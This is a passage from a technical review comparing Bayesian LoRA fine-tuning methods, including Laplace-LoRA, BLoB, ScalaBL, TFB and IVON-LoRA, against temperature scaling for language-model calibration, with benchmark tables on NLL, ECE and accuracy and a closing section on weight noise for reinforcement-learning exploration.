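Laplace-LoRA, which Adam Yang and others introduced in 2024, starts from an ordinary fine-tuned model. It estimates the curvature over the LoRA weights A and B with Kronecker factors, adds a prior precision and inverts the result to get a covariance S. Predictions come from the linearised network, whose outputs have covariance JSJᵀ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to those weights.

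J needs only a few rows for a multiple-choice question, but for free text it needs one for every token (word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) call this prohibitive in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*. With 4.5 million LoRA weights and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, J would take up 2.3 terabytes for each predicted token.

BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop, 2024) maximises the ELBO to learn a diagonal Gaussian over A and a single value for each entry of B. A sampled layer is

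W = W₀ + B(M + σ ∘ ε)

where M and σ hold the means and standard deviations of A. Because B mixes the rows of A, weights in the same column of W are correlated even though the entries of A are independent.

ScalaBL (2025) inserts a vector s of r random numbers between the factors B and A, so that W = W₀ + B diag(s) A, and learns a diagonal Gaussian over s. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, which adapts 65 matrices, BLoB needs 2.1 million variances and ScalaBL would need 520.

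Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB, 2025) adds noise to a trained adapter. It uses a singular value decomposition of B to rewrite B and A so that the r directions are perpendicular. It then divides the noise in each direction by the matching singular value, which gives the update the same amount of noise in all r directions. A binary search finds the largest noise scale that leaves the loss on a chosen dataset almost unchanged.

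IVON-LoRA, from Cong and colleagues, replaces the usual optimiser with IVON, which learns a diagonal Gaussian over both LoRA matrices, A and B. Sampling and updating add 1.5 milliseconds to the 167 milliseconds that the rest of a training step takes. After training, the method zeroes the 10% of each matrix's weights that have the largest variance.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, borrow from sparse Gaussian processes. They give each LoRA factor a small random matrix U, 9 × 9 in most of their experiments, and generate the factor as

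A = T₁UT₂ + noise

with a similar formula for B. T₁ and T₂ are matrices computed from a learned prior covariance. The distribution of U starts as a diagonal Gaussian, which a normalizing flow (a learned invertible transformation) then reshapes, so the final posterior is not Gaussian. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, removing the flow lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 79.0% and raised the NLL from 0.49 to 0.58.

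### Temperature scaling as a baseline

Temperature scaling keeps the ordinary fine-tuned weights and changes only how the model turns its output scores z into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A single number T, fitted on validation data, makes every prediction less confident if T is above 1 and more confident if T is below 1. Unlike the temperatures in earlier sections, T does not affect the weights. It also cannot change which answer is most probable.

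Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, built a benchmark that compares this baseline with several Bayesian methods. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and vision-language versions with 2 to 8 billion, for 5,000 steps with four examples per step. Sampling methods averaged ten predictions. Results are means over four random seeds, and the table gives the test NLL on OpenBookQA.

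| Model size | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.21 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 billion | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 8 billion | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 14 billion | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

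Temperature scaling matched BLoB almost exactly in models of 1.7 billion weights or more. Larger models also needed less correction, since the ordinary model's ECE fell from 0.209 at 0.6 billion weights to 0.046 at 14 billion.

Samplawski and colleagues argue that such tests cannot show much, because fine-tuning barely improves the model. On ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. The Bayesian methods therefore mostly corrected overconfidence that fine-tuning had introduced, which a single scalar can also do.

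Fine-tuning has more room to improve accuracy on Winogrande, a test of choosing which of two names fits a gap in a sentence. Fine-tuning on 640 examples raised accuracy from 51% to 76%. The next table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's NLL for four training set sizes.

| Training examples | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
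| 160 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 2.06 | 2.54 |
| 640 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| 2,558 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 10,234 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With 10,234 training examples, the Bayesian methods had almost no advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that these methods are most useful when data are scarce. But every run processed 20,000 examples in total, so the smallest training set was repeated 125 times and the largest about twice. This repetition probably caused some of the ordinary model's extreme overconfidence on small datasets, and stopping earlier might have prevented it.

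Temperature scaling also had extra labelled data. Its Winogrande validation set contained 30,164 examples, far more than any of the training sets. Fitting one number needs only a small fraction of these, but a practitioner with 160 labelled examples would have to hold some out of training. Even with the extra labels, temperature scaling did worse than three of the Bayesian methods at 2,558 training examples.

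The ensembles did much worse here than in the image experiments of the previous section. Their ten members shared the same frozen base model, and averaging them removed only part of the overconfidence.

### Questions about images

The benchmark's visual tasks gave similar results. On SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, the 8-billion-parameter vision-language model had an NLL of 0.98 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.27 with temperature scaling, 0.28 with BLoB and 0.27 with ScalaBL. With heavy noise added to the scans, the ordinarily fine-tuned model remained confident in its wrong answers, while temperature scaling and the Bayesian methods all gave much less confident predictions.

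Results on MathVerse, which asks mathematical questions about diagrams, give better evidence that a posterior helps. ScalaBL raised accuracy from 51.3% to 58.4%, but the test set has only 315 questions. Temperature scaling cannot raise accuracy. ScalaBL and temperature scaling had similar NLLs, 1.07 and 1.14.

The Bayesian methods had no such advantage on a larger dataset that the team generated. Each question shows the graph of a function and asks which of four formulas produced it. With 10,000 training examples, the ordinary model had an NLL of 0.09 and an accuracy of 96.6%, compared with 0.14 and 94.8% for ScalaBL.

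### Active learning

Samplawski and colleagues used the same graph questions to test active learning. Each model started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly added the ten it ranked highest among 1,000 random candidates, retraining from scratch each time. The Bayesian methods ranked candidates by how much their sampled models disagreed. Ordinary and temperature-scaled models have no samples to compare, so they ranked candidates by the entropy (spread) of their predicted probabilities.

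All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than the ordinary and temperature-scaled models. ScalaBL did best, followed by ensembles and TFB, while BLoB did about as well as dropout, which switches off random weights at prediction time. The researchers suspect that Laplace-LoRA did poorly because it had too few examples to estimate the curvature.

This is the benchmark's clearest evidence for Bayesian adaptation, though the scores combine two effects. A Bayesian method might choose more informative examples, or it might predict better from any small training set. Comparing each method with random selection, as Foong and colleagues did for small networks, would separate the two.

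### Memory and time

In the benchmark, Laplace-LoRA needed far more memory at prediction time than any other method, and the difference grew with model size. The sampling methods used about as much memory as an ordinary adapter because they ran their ten samples one after another, but this made them much slower. Zhang and colleagues found that BLoB took about ten times as long as ordinary LoRA to evaluate, but only 6% longer to train.

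Lin and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA added less than 1% to peak memory on Winogrande. They discuss memory use during training, so their figure may not include the memory needed to compute J for predictions. This could explain the difference from the benchmark.

### Gains reported by other teams

Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on six question-answering datasets. The table gives averages over these datasets, then results for models trained on OpenBookQA and tested on college-level questions in five subjects. "Mean" rows use only the average weights, and "sampled" rows average over ten draws.

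| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | College accuracy | College ECE | College NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 | 42.1% | 0.342 | 2.16 |
| Laplace-LoRA, Kronecker | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 | 42.1% | 0.119 | 1.37 |
| Laplace-LoRA, diagonal | 76.4% | 0.199 | 0.69 | 42.1% | 0.084 | 1.30 |
| BLoB, mean | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 | 41.2% | 0.162 | 1.33 |
| BLoB, sampled | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 | 39.6% | 0.120 | 1.29 |
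| IVON-LoRA, mean | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 | 42.4% | 0.131 | 1.29 |
| IVON-LoRA, sampled | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 | 41.8% | 0.120 | 1.27 |

IVON-LoRA had the highest accuracy on the six datasets, but BLoB and Kronecker Laplace-LoRA were better calibrated. Most of IVON-LoRA's improvement in NLL was already present when predicting with the posterior mean alone, so it came from training with noise and from pruning rather than from averaging over the posterior. Cong and colleagues did not include temperature scaling, which can greatly reduce the NLL of an overconfident model like their ordinary model.

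They also tested generated answers, where one scalar is a weaker substitute. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, they took a majority vote over 32 answers from a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 66.9% with ordinary LoRA, 68.3% with IVON-LoRA's mean weights and 68.7% with answers from four sampled models. With 512 answers from 64 sampled models, the gain over ordinary LoRA grew to 3.7 percentage points, but these results required pruning.

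Lin and colleagues compared their method with temperature scaling. Across six question-answering datasets with Llama-2-7B, their method had an average NLL of 0.56, against 0.60 for temperature scaling and 0.53 for BLoB. The difference from temperature scaling was larger on unfamiliar questions. For models trained on OpenBookQA and tested in four university and professional subjects, the average NLL was 1.28 for their method, 1.41 for temperature scaling and 1.79 for BLoB.

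On MATH, a set of competition problems, Lin and colleagues scored the models' written reasoning. Their method cut the NLL of a 14-billion-parameter model from 2.17 to 0.51 and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 1.10 to 0.72. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single scalar, lowered them only to 1.96 and 1.02, respectively. These are the strongest published results here against the view that one scalar is enough. But the team also trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities on its own, so some of the improvement may not come from the posterior.

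The number of random quantities seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues trained A and B without uncertainty and also learned the probability of switching each of the r components on or off, which added 520 numbers to the 4.5 million LoRA weights of Llama-3.1-8B. They reported an average NLL of 0.43 across six datasets, the same as BLoB with its 2.1 million variances, compared with 0.73 for ordinary LoRA. They did not test temperature scaling either.

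### How the noise and the prior are set

IVON minimises the average training loss plus 1/λ times the divergence from the prior, where λ is the effective sample size. Setting λ to N, the number of training examples, corresponds to the ordinary ELBO. Cong and colleagues instead set λ to 500,000 for three of their question-answering datasets and to a million for the other three. The datasets have between about 640 and 9,400 training examples, so λ was roughly 100 to 800 times N.

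At the start of training, λ = 500,000 gives each LoRA weight a standard deviation of about 0.02, compared with 0.56 for λ = 640. IVON-LoRA's posterior is therefore very cold, with a temperature between about 0.001 and 0.01. Under the rule κ = P/N from Harvey and colleagues' data-emphasized ELBO, λ would equal P, which is about 2.3 million for these adapters. The values chosen by hand are only two to five times smaller.

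The user can also change λ after training. When Cong and colleagues multiplied it by five for the college questions, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 42.9%, while ECE and NLL hardly changed.

TFB searches for its noise level, and the result can depend on the data used for the search. The Bayesian Adaptation Gym used the training set, with a tolerance of 0.3% in the loss. After 640 Winogrande examples, TFB reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's NLL only from 2.61 to 1.87. A heavily fine-tuned model already fits its training examples closely, so even a little noise may push the loss past the tolerance.

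BLoB gives A a standard Gaussian prior and multiplies the divergence by an adjustable weight. B has no prior, so its scale can compensate for the fixed width of A's prior. Doubling the prior standard deviation of A, doubling M and σ to match, and halving B would leave both the predictions and the divergence unchanged. The scale of B therefore plays the same role as the signal amplitude σ_f in linear regression, and BLoB learns it through the ELBO. Lin and colleagues' method also learns the prior covariance and a noise scale.

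### Signs of underfitting and excess variance

Learning the signal amplitude through the ELBO with a diagonal covariance makes linear models underfit. Some of the benchmark's results resemble this underfitting. On Winogrande with 640 examples, BLoB's accuracy with the 0.6-billion model was 50.1%, no better than guessing between two names, while ordinary LoRA reached 57.4%. BLoB's NLL was 0.694, almost the same as the 0.693 of a model that always gives each name a 50% probability. As the training set grew to 10,234 examples, BLoB's accuracy rose to 58.1%, close to ordinary LoRA's 58.8%.

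A reader who looked only at NLL and ECE would miss this failure. The ordinary model was so overconfident, with an NLL of 3.98, that a model which had learned nothing scored far better.

Other results fit the explanation less well. ScalaBL has only a few hundred random numbers, which should keep this bias small, but it was also near chance in some of the small models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it trailed ordinary LoRA most clearly with the largest Winogrande training set, at 82.5% against 85.9%. The linear theory predicts that more data reduces underfitting, so slow training is a more likely cause of that gap.

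Cong and colleagues' two versions of Laplace-LoRA come closer to a direct test because they use the same trained weights. On ARC-Easy, the diagonal version had an accuracy of 80.5% and an ECE of 0.345, while the Kronecker version had an accuracy of 87.9% and an ECE of 0.151. Overconfidence can contribute no more than the error rate to the ECE. The diagonal version's error rate was 0.195, so at least 0.150 of its ECE must come from underconfident predictions. This underconfidence matches the excess variance that a diagonal covariance produces near the training data in linear regression.

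On the college questions, however, the diagonal version had the lower ECE and NLL. All the models tended to be overconfident there, so extra variance helped. This is consistent with the linear theory, in which a diagonal covariance can stay close to the prior in every direction when there are millions of weights and a few thousand examples.

A Kronecker-factored covariance can also give poor calibration. In the Bayesian Adaptation Gym, Laplace-LoRA with the 14-billion model had 97.2% accuracy on ARC-Easy but an ECE of 0.408, so its confidence was far too low. The benchmark copied each method's settings from its original code, and a prior that suited earlier models may have been too wide for this one.

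None of these comparisons includes an exact posterior or a long Monte Carlo run, so they cannot show how much of the error comes from the covariance and how much from the prior, the training or the model itself.

### Noise on the full model

IVON can also cover every weight of a language model, as when Shen and colleagues used it to train GPT-2. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* applies it to two models with seven billion weights, apparently perturbing every weight, and uses the noise for exploration rather than to estimate uncertainty.

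The setting is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, that problem provides no training signal. Sampling words at a higher temperature makes the answers more varied but cannot change which word is most probable at each step, whereas adding noise to the weights can.

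The most successful version drew four perturbed models and took four answers from each. Compared with the same training without weight noise, it raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 43.0% to 44.0% for Olmo 3 and from 45.4% to 46.9% for Qwen2.5-Math. The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.5 points. On a coding benchmark, Olmo 3's score rose from 13.8 to 15.2. The method took about 1.5 times as long to run because the software handles frequent weight changes inefficiently.

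The amount of noise needed careful tuning. For Olmo 3, λ = 10⁹ worked best. Training collapsed to a score of zero at λ = 10⁸, and λ = 10¹⁰ gave 41.4%, worse than using no noise. The best λ is about 59,000 times the number of training problems, which is about 17,000, so the spread of the weights is a poor measure of their uncertainty given the data.

The learned variances were also nearly uniform after an initial stage of supervised training with IVON, when fewer than 8% of the curvature values had moved more than 10% from their common starting point. Fadel and colleagues found much the same in an image classifier. Starting reinforcement learning from these values instead of a constant made no clear difference. But replacing IVON's noise with fixed isotropic noise of the same overall size made the method worse than training without weight noise, so the differences in variance that IVON learned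 during reinforcement learning seem to have mattered.
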